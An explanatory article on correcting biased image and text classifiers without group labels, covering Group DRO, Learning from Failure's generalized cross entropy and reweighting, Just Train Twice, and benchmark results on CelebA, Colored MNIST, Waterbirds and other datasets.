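# Learning from a biased classifier: correcting biased models without group labels

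## What is a biased classifier, and why correct it without group labels?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train it on examples paired with the right answers, adjusting it until its answers match them as often as possible. Training examples usually also contain patterns that have nothing to do with the task, and the model can learn these too. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) describes a classifier that recognizes cows by the grassland around them and then fails on a cow at a beach.

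Researchers call such a classifier biased. Some cases are harmless, like the cow, while others bear on fairness because the regularity involves people's gender, race or religion. One family of correction methods uses two models. The first learns to rely on the misleading regularity, and the second is then trained with more weight on the examples the first gets wrong. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to record these attributes for the people in the data.

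### A hair-colour classifier that fails blond men

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs, often used to train classifiers to tell blond hair from other hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs, or 0.9%, show blond men, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The table below gives invented results for 10,000 test photographs, with about the same shares of blond people (15%) and blond men (1%) as the real data.

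| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 30 of 100 correct (30%) | 1,190 of 1,400 correct (85%) |
| Not blond | 3,960 of 4,000 correct (99%) | 4,320 of 4,500 correct (96%) |

The model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 photographs correctly, an average accuracy of 95%, but it misclassifies 70 of the 100 blond men.

Much of the vocabulary for this situation comes from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). The target attribute is what the classifier is meant to predict, here hair colour. The bias attribute is another property of the input that is correlated with the target in the training data, here gender. A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the target from the bias attribute, in this case "women are blond and men are not". Examples that the shortcut classifies correctly (blond women and non-blond men) are called bias-aligned, and those it misclassifies (blond men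 and non-blond women) are called bias-conflicting. A group is all the examples that share one target value and one bias-attribute value, so each cell of the table is a group. A group label is an annotation that identifies an example's group.

CelebA fits this vocabulary only loosely. Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset as one in which the bias attribute $a_b$ almost completely determines the target $y$. They write this as $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, meaning that knowing $a_b$ leaves almost no uncertainty about $y$. With the counts in the table, knowing a person's gender lowers the uncertainty about hair colour only from 0.61 bits to 0.53. Most women are not blond, so a model that used the shortcut alone, labelling every woman blond and every man not blond, would get just 54% of the photographs right. Gender is informative mainly about men, of whom 1 in 41 is blond, compared with nearly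 1 in 4 women. A model that combines gender with what it detects of the hair will therefore tend to misclassify blond men much more often than non-blond women.

Real measurements follow this pattern. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary classifier to detect blond hair in CelebA photographs. Its average accuracy was 95.6%, but it scored 99.3% on non-blond men, 95.1% on non-blond women, 89.1% on blond women and 47.2% on blond men. It was more accurate on non-blond women, who contradict the shortcut, than on blond women, who conform to it. Liu and colleagues suspect that it made errors on blond women because only 15% of the training photographs are labeled blond. The dataset is therefore imbalanced in two ways, and a classifier does not always do badly on a bias-conflicting group.

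### Scoring the model

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction for input $x_i$ with label $y_i$ gets worse. Every photograph counts equally, and a group therefore counts in proportion to its size. If the invented model corrected all 70 of its errors on blond men, its average accuracy would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

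Other measures show the failure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 30%. Unbiased accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, with each group counted equally, here (30 + 85 + 99 + 96) / 4 = 77.5%.

The fairness literature more often compares demographic groups with each other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion they call equalized odds: among people with the same true outcome, the prediction must not depend on the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$, a true outcome $Y$ and a protected attribute $A$ with two values, this means

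$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates ($y=1$) and equal false-positive rates ($y=0$) across groups. In the table, the true-positive rate, the share of blond people whom the model classifies as blond, is 30% for men and 85% for women. The false-positive rate, the share of non-blond people whom it classifies as blond, is 1% for men and 4% for women. The equalized odds gap consists of these two differences, 55 points and 3 points. It can be summarized as the larger difference or as the average of the two (29 points), and *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021) uses both versions. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates.

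The next table gives the measures for the invented model, two crude rules applied to the same 10,000 photographs, and the real classifier of Liu and colleagues. That classifier's values in the last two columns follow from its four group accuracies.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Equalized odds gap (larger difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 95% | 30% | 77.5% | 55 points |
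| Calls nobody blond | 85% | 0% | 50% | 0 points |
| Calls all women and no men blond | 54% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Real ERM model, Liu and colleagues | 95.6% | 47.2% | 82.7% | 41.9 points |

A classifier that never predicts blond has no gap. More generally, Hardt and colleagues note that any constant prediction trivially satisfies equalized odds. A small gap is therefore valuable only if the classifier is also reasonably accurate.

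Average accuracy is almost no help in detecting poor accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues report ERM results on CelebA for four training set-ups, which differ in how long training lasted and how strongly it penalized large parameters. Average test accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.8%, while accuracy on the worst group ranged from 25.0% to 47.8%. The set-up with the highest average accuracy did not have the highest worst-group accuracy.

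### What group labels make possible

If every training example has a group label, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the group that the current example belongs to.

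On its own, Group DRO did not help on CelebA, where both it and ERM ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of the test set. Large neural networks can fit every training example, including the blond men, and once all training losses are near zero, the worst group no longer stands out. When Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3% with early stopping and 86.7% with a strong penalty on large parameters. In their final comparison, with settings tuned for both methods, Group DRO reached 88.9% on the worst group, compared with 47.8% for ERM, while its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 92.9% compared with 94.9%.

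Group DRO has since become a widely used baseline, though it can overfit small groups, as Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. Liu and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for methods that train without group labels. Group DRO can also work with imperfect labels. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was still 78.9%.

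### Why the labels are often missing

Jung and colleagues list several obstacles to collecting group labels, which would be the obvious response to results like these. Image datasets, unlike tables of personal records, seldom include gender or ethnicity, so people have to add these labels by hand. Sensitive attributes are also personal information under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. According to Jung and colleagues, this means a developer would need every user's permission to collect the attributes and could not keep them indefinitely.

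Group labeling also takes more work as the number of attributes grows. Liu and colleagues point out that to label comments for a toxicity classifier, annotators must mark every demographic identity each comment mentions.

Some bias attributes are missing from a dataset because nobody thought to record them. Labelling them requires workers who understand the bias, and finding the bias can be a research project in itself. Nam and colleagues cite the discovery that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, rely more on texture than on shape. To establish this, researchers had to synthesize images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) also object in *NeuronTune* that group labels are external to the model and may not match the shortcut that a particular model has learned.

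Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data does not solve the problem. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because a model can reconstruct the attribute from other features. For example, a model can infer gender from a photograph of a face, which has no gender column to delete.

Labelling only a fraction of the data is a possible compromise, but existing fairness methods perform poorly with partial labels. Jung and colleagues tested a method that needs group labels, training it only on the labelled images in UTKFace, another set of face photographs. When the labelled share fell from 100% to 10%, accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 73.9% and the largest accuracy gap between groups grew from 24 to 36 points. They also found that another such method, trained on a small labelled subset, gave less fair results than ordinary training on all the images.

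Methods accordingly differ in how much group information they demand:

- Labels for training: Group DRO needs a group label for every training example.
- Labels for validation only: the method trains without group labels, but developers use them in a smaller held-out set to choose settings and decide when to stop. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, works this way.
- No labels: neither training nor the choice of settings uses group information. *NeuronTune* and Learning beyond Classes, the 2024 method of the same three researchers, aim at this level.

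Zheng and colleagues expect somewhat lower performance at the last level, since the developer has no information about which correlations will break in the test data. Much of the work advertised as training without group labels belongs to the middle level, because it still uses them for validation. Labeling a validation set takes less work than labeling a training set, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments the validation sets were 2 to 10 times smaller. But validation labels help little with an attribute nobody thought of, because someone still has to suspect the correlation and define the groups, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Computing worst-group accuracy on a test set also requires group labels, however the model was trained.

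### The test datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature.

- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits with added colour; in the version of Nam and colleagues, between 95% and 99.5% of the training images show the digit in the colour paired with it.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures of ten kinds of object, most of them degraded in a way that is typical of their kind, for instance with artificial snow or fog.
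- Waterbirds is a set that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images.
- CelebA has 202,599 photographs with 40 recorded attributes each, and most studies use hair colour as the target and gender as the bias attribute.
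- CivilComments contains online comments that a classifier must sort into toxic and non-toxic, where toxicity is correlated with the mention of any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim.

In Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, researchers added the correlation and know exactly how strong it is. The correlations in CelebA and CivilComments were already in the data and are messier. CivilComments, for example, has 16 groups that overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

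### The name of the method

"Learning from a biased classifier" describes the approach but is not the established name of any one method. Nam and colleagues published the idea as Learning from Failure (LfF), subtitled "Training Debiased Classifier from Biased Classifier", and *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) calls LfF a pioneering method for debiasing without bias labels. The abbreviation LBC already stands for both Learning beyond Classes, which relabels the training data according to the attributes a biased classifier relies on, and label bias correction, a reweighting method that requires group labels.

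Label bias correction is meant for data whose labels are wrong, as if annotators had marked many blond men "not blond". In the hair-colour example, the labels are taken to be right and the fault lies in what the model learned from them. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that a well-meaning but prejudiced agent started with true, unbiased labels and changed them as little as possible for a given amount of bias. From this assumption they derive a weight for each example, and they prove that training on the biased labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of inputs. In practice, the algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it violates a fairness criterion such as equalized odds, adjusts the weights and trains again. Measuring the violation requires knowing which examples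 belong to the protected group.

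## How can a deliberately biased model train a less biased one?

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two neural networks, a biased model and a debiased model, side by side on the same data. The biased model's loss function makes it rely on the shortcut more than ordinary training would, and its losses determine how much each example counts in training the debiased model. After training, only the debiased model makes predictions.

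Nam and colleagues based this design on two observations. A correlation in the training data misleads a network only if the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target. In that case, the network learns the bias-aligned examples before the bias-conflicting ones.

### When a correlation does harm

Nam and colleagues trained networks to predict either the digit or its colour from Colored MNIST images in which the two were strongly correlated. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the two attributes are the object and the type of corruption. The test images contained every combination of attributes equally often, so relying on the correlation was of little help. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on data without the correlation.

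| Dataset | Target | Bias attribute | Accuracy after biased training data | Accuracy after unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation lowers accuracy by 46 points when the target is the digit and by 57 points when it is the object. The same kind of correlation lowers accuracy by at most 1.3 points when the target is colour or corruption.

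Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on unbiased test data than training on unbiased data does, and benign if it doesn't. They explain the difference by ease of learning. A network can reduce its training loss by using either the target attribute or the one correlated with it, and it learns whichever is easier. Colour is easier to learn than the shape of a digit, so a network trained to recognize digits learns colours instead. The bias is benign when the target is colour, because the network then learns colour without relying on the digit.

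The two terms describe only the damage, and the role of ease of learning is inferred from it. A further experiment tested this inference by changing how conspicuous the bias attribute was. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 35.37% at the mildest of four levels of corruption to 22.72% at the most severe. That fits the explanation, although severe corruption also makes the object itself harder to recognize. On Colored MNIST, the researchers changed how much the shade of each colour varied between images. Accuracy stayed between 49.66% and 50.97% at all four levels, perhaps because even the most variable colours were still much easier to learn than digits.

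### Which examples the network learns first

The second observation is that, under a malignant bias, the network fits the bias-aligned examples first. Their loss quickly drops to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only when the aligned examples have almost no loss left. The initial rise makes sense if the network is learning the shortcut, since it then becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer for every conflicting example. Under a benign bias, the loss curves for the two groups are almost indistinguishable.

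Nam and colleagues see a parallel in experiments by Arpit and colleagues (2017) on training data with some random labels. The networks first learned the patterns common to correctly labelled examples and only later memorized the random labels.

This timing can substitute for group labels, because an example with a high loss early in training is probably bias-conflicting. But the signal is temporary, since an ordinary network later learns many of the conflicting examples too. LfF therefore needs a first model that keeps failing on them.

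### Making the biased model more biased

Classifiers usually train with cross entropy, a loss equal to $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For its biased model, LfF uses generalized cross entropy (GCE) instead:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross entropy. At $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. LfF uses $q = 0.7$.

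The effect of the new loss lies in its gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in a training step. The derivative of cross entropy with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, and that of GCE is $-p^{q-1}$, which is $p^q$ times as large. It follows that

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

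With $q = 0.7$, an example that the network classifies correctly with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, while an example with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%.

These factors have to be considered together with the cross-entropy gradient, which is larger for examples the network gets wrong. The size of this gradient with respect to the score of the correct class (the number the network computes before converting its scores into probabilities) is $1 - p$.

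| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy gradient | Factor $p^{0.7}$ | GCE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Suppose that 99% of the examples are aligned and have reached $p = 0.99$, while the other 1% conflict with the bias and have $p = 0.01$. Under cross entropy, each conflicting example has a gradient 99 times as large as that of an aligned one, which offsets their small number, so the two groups contribute equally to the next training step. An ordinary network therefore starts to learn the conflicting examples at this stage, which is when Nam and colleagues saw the loss on those examples begin to fall. Under GCE, the conflicting examples contribute only about 4% of the total gradient, so training does little to move the network away from the shortcut.

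*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) originally proposed the GCE loss for training data with labelling errors. A classifier tends to assign a low probability to the given label of a mislabelled example, and GCE limits the influence of such examples. In a biased dataset with correct labels, the low-probability examples are mainly the bias-conflicting ones. Limiting their influence harms the classifier, and LfF uses this effect to train its biased model.

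### Weighting the examples for the debiased model

The debiased model trains with ordinary cross entropy, multiplied for each example $x$ by a weight that Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x) + \mathrm{CE}_D(x)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the cross entropies of the biased and the debiased model on that example. The weight lies between 0 and 1. It is one half if both models do equally well and approaches 1 if the biased model does much worse.

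Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch, a small random selection of training examples.
2. Update the biased model with GCE, counting every example equally.
3. Compute $W$ for each example in the mini-batch from the losses of the two models.
4. Update the debiased model with cross entropy multiplied by $W$.

The table below works through the weights for invented probabilities at two stages of training.

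| Stage and type of example | Biased model's $p$ | Debiased model's $p$ | $\mathrm{CE}_B$ | $\mathrm{CE}_D$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, aligned | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.051 | 0.511 | 0.09 |
| Early, conflicting | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.996 | 0.916 | 0.77 |
| Late, aligned | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Late, conflicting | 0.001 | 0.9 | 6.908 | 0.105 | 0.985 |

If 1% of the training examples conflict with the bias, the early weights raise those examples' share of the total weight from 1% to about 8%. The late weights raise it to about 51%, so the debiased model effectively trains on a balanced dataset. The correction grows as the biased model becomes more confident in the shortcut, so nobody has to choose its strength in advance.

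The method also depends on the biased model continuing to fit the aligned examples better than the other model does. If both models reached $p = 0.99$ on them, each aligned example would have a weight of one half, and the share of the conflicting examples would fall back to between 1% and 2%.

Because the loss on a single example fluctuates from one pass through the data to the next, LfF computes the weights from an exponential moving average of each example's losses, with a decay of 0.7.

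Other researchers had already used a biased model to correct a second one, but they had to know what kind of bias was involved. Cadene and colleagues (2019) worked on systems that answer questions about pictures, and their biased model received only the question. In ReBias, Bahng and colleagues (2020) used a network with small capacity to capture local texture. Nam and colleagues argue that LfF requires knowing only whether the bias behaves like those they observed. They also assume that the training data contain some bias-conflicting examples.

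### Results on synthetic data in 2020

Nam and colleagues tested LfF on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with four different shares of bias-aligned training images. At the highest share, 99.5%, only 300 of the 60,000 training images in Colored MNIST conflict with the bias, or about 30 per digit. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, 250 of the 50,000 do. They used a small network with three hidden layers for Colored MNIST and a small 20-layer image network for Corrupted CIFAR-10.

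The next table gives unbiased accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Aligned share | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
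| | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

LfF improved on ordinary training at every share of aligned examples, by 8 to 28 points, but much of the damage remained. At 99% aligned, LfF closed about half of the gap to the 96.41% that an ordinary network would have reached if trained on unbiased digits. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it closed about a third of the gap.

Surprisingly, LfF also beat Group DRO, which had the group labels. Discussing a similar result on face photographs, Nam and colleagues point out that Group DRO is designed to improve performance on the worst group, not unbiased accuracy. Group DRO may also have overfitted because the groups were so small. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, 90 of them bias-conflicting, so 300 conflicting images leave only three or four for each conflicting group. On a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with mostly noise and blur as corruptions,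 LfF was again ahead except at 99.5%, where the two methods were nearly equal (34.11% for LfF and 34.25% for Group DRO).

The comparison also included REPAIR, which reweights the training examples using bias labels, and HEX, which tries to remove texture information from what the network learns. LfF had higher unbiased accuracy than both in every setting. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% of training examples bias-aligned, REPAIR reached 56.40% and HEX 41.38%.

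LfF's higher unbiased accuracy comes with much lower accuracy on aligned images, which have little effect on the overall score because they make up only a tenth of the Colored MNIST test set. The ordinary network's overall score of 35.34% reflects nearly perfect accuracy on the aligned images and 28.15% on the conflicting ones. LfF scored 63.49% on the conflicting images, and its overall score implies similar accuracy on the aligned ones. On new images with the same mixture as the training data, the ordinary network would therefore be right more than 99% of the time and the LfF network less than two-thirds of the time. LfF is the better choice only if the correlation is likely to fail to hold in use, or if errors on the minority matter far more than other errors.

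### Which parts of the method matter

Nam and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see what it contributes. They replaced GCE with ordinary cross entropy in the biased model and left the rest of LfF unchanged. With 99% of the training data aligned, nearly all of LfF's benefit disappeared.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF with cross entropy in the biased model | LfF |
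|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

Training curves suggest why. Both an ordinary network and the GCE-trained model soon classified all aligned images correctly. The ordinary network also classified about half of the conflicting images correctly, while the GCE-trained model did little better on them than random guessing. The ordinary network had thus partly learned the target attribute. When such a network serves as the biased model, its loss is low on many conflicting examples, so $W$ no longer distinguishes them from aligned ones.

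A second ablation kept the biased model but changed how it influences the debiased one. It replaced the weights with the rule from RUBi, the method of Cadene and colleagues, in which the biased model's output masks the main model's predictions. On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, this variant reached 52.41% accuracy, about 2 points more than ordinary training and almost 22 points less than LfF. The weighting therefore matters as much as the choice of loss, at least on this dataset.

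### Photographs of actions

For a more realistic test, apart from face photographs, Nam and colleagues assembled the Biased Action Recognition dataset (BAR). It contains photographs of six actions, each of which has a typical setting:

- climbing on a rock wall
- diving under water
- fishing at the water's surface
- racing on a paved track
- throwing on a playing field
- pole vaulting against the sky

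Crowd workers sorted the images by answering questions about what each one showed. The 1,941 images with typical settings became the training set, and 654 images with other settings, such as those of climbers who weren't on a natural rock wall, became the test set.

LfF averaged 62.98% accuracy on the test images, compared with 51.85% for ordinary training and 59.74% for ReBias. It was more accurate than ordinary training on all six actions, with the largest gain on climbing (from 59.05% to 79.36%) and the smallest on vaulting (from 66.92% to 71.75%). On diving, LfF raised accuracy from 16.56% to 34.59%, but ReBias reached 51.57%.

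There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Ordinary training gave very uneven results on BAR, with a spread of about 17 points between runs for climbing alone, and the test set has only 42 images of fishing. BAR is also an odd match for LfF because all the images with untypical settings went into the test set, which should leave hardly any bias-conflicting examples in the training set to upweight. Nam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the method's emphasis on relatively hard training images.

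Later results do not show the same benefit. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) report 68.30% accuracy on BAR for LfF and 68.00% for ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their ordinary network was more accurate than the LfF network of 2020, so much of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline. Their own method, which ranks training examples by how strongly they show the shortcut, reached 75.36%.

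### Re-runs on Colored MNIST and other data

Researchers still use the synthetic designs of 2020. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025), for example, trains on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with similarly small minorities and compares its method with LfF. It takes the baseline results from an earlier publication, so it does not independently check them.

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) reran LfF on Colored MNIST and reported accuracy separately for conflicting and aligned images. They used two methods to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, to keep from a training run. The realistic method kept the checkpoint that did best on validation images with the same bias as the training data. The other kept the one that did best on the conflicting test images, which a developer without group labels could not do.

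| Conflicting share in training | Checkpoint chosen on | ERM, conflicting images | LfF, conflicting images | ERM, aligned images | LfF, aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Biased validation data | 76.79% | 86.89% | 99.38% | 96.22% |
| 5% | Conflicting test images | 77.33% | 88.47% | 99.40% | 93.20% |
| 1% | Biased validation data | 37.84% | 50.44% | 99.78% | 94.67% |
| 1% | Conflicting test images | 40.56% | 71.04% | 99.83% | 82.27% |
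| 0% | Biased validation data | 0.56% | 1.13% | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| 0% | Conflicting test images | 0.98% | 8.17% | 99.96% | 71.25% |

With 1% conflicting images and the favourable choice of checkpoint, LfF gained 30 points on conflicting images. This is close to the 2020 result, where accuracy rose from 44.83% to 74.19% with the same share. With the realistic choice, the gain shrank to 13 points. With 5% conflicting images, the choice hardly mattered, and LfF gained at least 10 points either way. The method therefore worked in an independent test on Colored MNIST, but when conflicting examples are very rare, much of the benefit depends on stopping training at the right point.

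The last two rows confirm the assumption about conflicting examples. If every digit always has its own colour, nothing in the training data favours the digit over the colour, and reweighting cannot change that. The result was different on Waterbirds, whose images are less artificial. Even with no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land in the training set, LfF raised accuracy on conflicting images from 21.74% to 39.91% under the realistic choice of checkpoint, while accuracy on aligned images fell from 95.09% to 83.47%. The results may differ because some backgrounds are less distinctive than others, so the shortcut fails on some aligned images too. Seo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a set of cat and dog photographs biased by fur colour, where LfF gained 10 points on conflicting images and lost 14 on aligned ones.

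Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Mitigator*, compared twelve correction methods under a common protocol, with larger networks and more complicated biases. On Waterbirds, this time with the usual 5% of conflicting images, LfF had a worst-group accuracy of 94.42%. It is hard to say how much of that was due to LfF, because the comparison has no result for ordinary training. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large network outputs and does not try to find bias-conflicting examples, scored almost the same at 94.10%.

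LfF did much worse on UrbanCars, a set of composite images with two shortcuts, since the type of car is correlated with both the background and a second object. Its worst-group accuracy was 46.88%, compared with 72.48% for JTT. Kappiyath and colleagues list lower figures for the same dataset from earlier work, 35.60% for LfF and 33.20% for ordinary training.

ImageNet-9 is a collection of everyday photographs in nine categories, with no biases specified in advance. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether networks could still recognize the objects against random backgrounds. LfF correctly classified 81.47% of these images. Five of the other six methods scored between 85.64% and 89.64%, and the sixth failed to train properly. LfF was also less accurate than those five on the unaltered photographs.

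LfF can do worse than ordinary training. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Kappiyath and colleagues report that LfF lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 76.13% to 70.26%. It reduced the additional loss on one altered test set from 26.64 to 17.57 points, but increased it on another from 5.53 to 8.10 points. On MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy was 63.6% with LfF and 66.8% without it.

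## How else can the biased model's errors be turned into weights?

The weight in LfF is a heuristic. It grows when the biased model does worse than the debiased one, but no calculation shows that it grows by the right amount. We can calculate the right amount, at least for an idealized biased model, and use it to judge the other rules.

### The weight that removes the correlation

Let $p(y, b)$ be the share of training examples with target $y$ and bias attribute $b$. The two are correlated if $p(y \mid b)$, the share of target $y$ among examples with attribute $b$, differs from its overall share $p(y)$. To remove the correlation, give each example the weight

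$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid b)}.$$

The weighted share of each combination is then

$$p(y,b)\,\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid b)} = p(b)\,p(y),$$

which is what it means for $y$ and $b$ to be independent. If all classes are equally common, $p(y)$ is the same for every example and the weight reduces to $1/p(y \mid b)$. If they aren't, this shorter formula also gives every class the same total weight.

If two classes are equally common and 99% of the data is bias-aligned, an aligned example has $p(y \mid b) = 0.99$ and a conflicting one has 0.01, so a conflicting example should count 99 times as much as an aligned one. Among 10,000 examples, the 100 conflicting ones then have the same total weight as the 9,900 aligned ones.

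*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* derives the weight $1/p(y \mid b)$ and connects it to inverse propensity weighting, a technique for estimating causal effects from observational data. If doctors give a drug mostly to young patients, a statistician can weight each patient by the inverse of the probability that someone their age would receive the treatment they did. Age then no longer distorts the comparison between treated and untreated patients. For the classifier, the bias attribute corresponds to age, and the attribute that defines the class to the treatment.

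Without labels for $b$, we can't compute $p(y \mid b)$ by counting, but a biased model can provide it. Cross entropy is lowest when predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so a model that uses only $b$ will output $p(y \mid b)$. The ideal weight is then the inverse of the probability this model assigns to the true label.

Unlike this ideal, real biased models also learn part of the target, and their probabilities may be more extreme than the frequencies in the data.

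### Just Train Twice

JTT avoids the second problem by ignoring the probabilities and using only whether the first model is right or wrong. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Collect all the training examples that this model misclassifies, called the error set $E$.
3. Train a second model with ERM on data in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

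The second model therefore minimizes the weighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $w_i$ is $\lambda$ for examples in the error set and 1 for all others. With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training. The first run has to be short because a large network would eventually fit all the training examples and leave the error set empty. Unlike LfF, JTT needs no special loss function, and it computes the weights only once.

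Suppose there are 1,000 training images, 50 of them bias-conflicting. The first model misclassifies 40 of the 50 and 30 of the other 950, so the error set has 70 images. With $\lambda = 20$, the weights add up as follows:

| Type of image | In the error set | Not in the error set | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 40 × 20 = 800 | 10 | 810 | 35% |
| Aligned | 30 × 20 = 600 | 920 | 1,520 | 65% |

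Upweighting by a factor of 20 raises the conflicting share from 5% to about 35%. For two balanced classes, the ideal weight would be 19 and the ideal share 50%, so a factor of 20 would have been almost exactly right if the error set had contained all the conflicting images and nothing else. With the imperfect error set, reaching 50% takes a factor of 91, and no factor can raise the share above 57%, the proportion of conflicting images in the error set. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on both the data and the first model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues choose it by trying different values on a validation set with group labels.

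They tested JTT on datasets including Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the second sentence of a pair can follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Pairs labelled as contradictions often have a negation such as "never" in the second sentence, which a model can use as a shortcut. On Waterbirds, they chose to train the first model for 60 epochs and upweighted its errors by a factor of 100, compared with 2 epochs and a factor of 6 on MultiNLI.

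| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| LfF | 91.2% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 93.5% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

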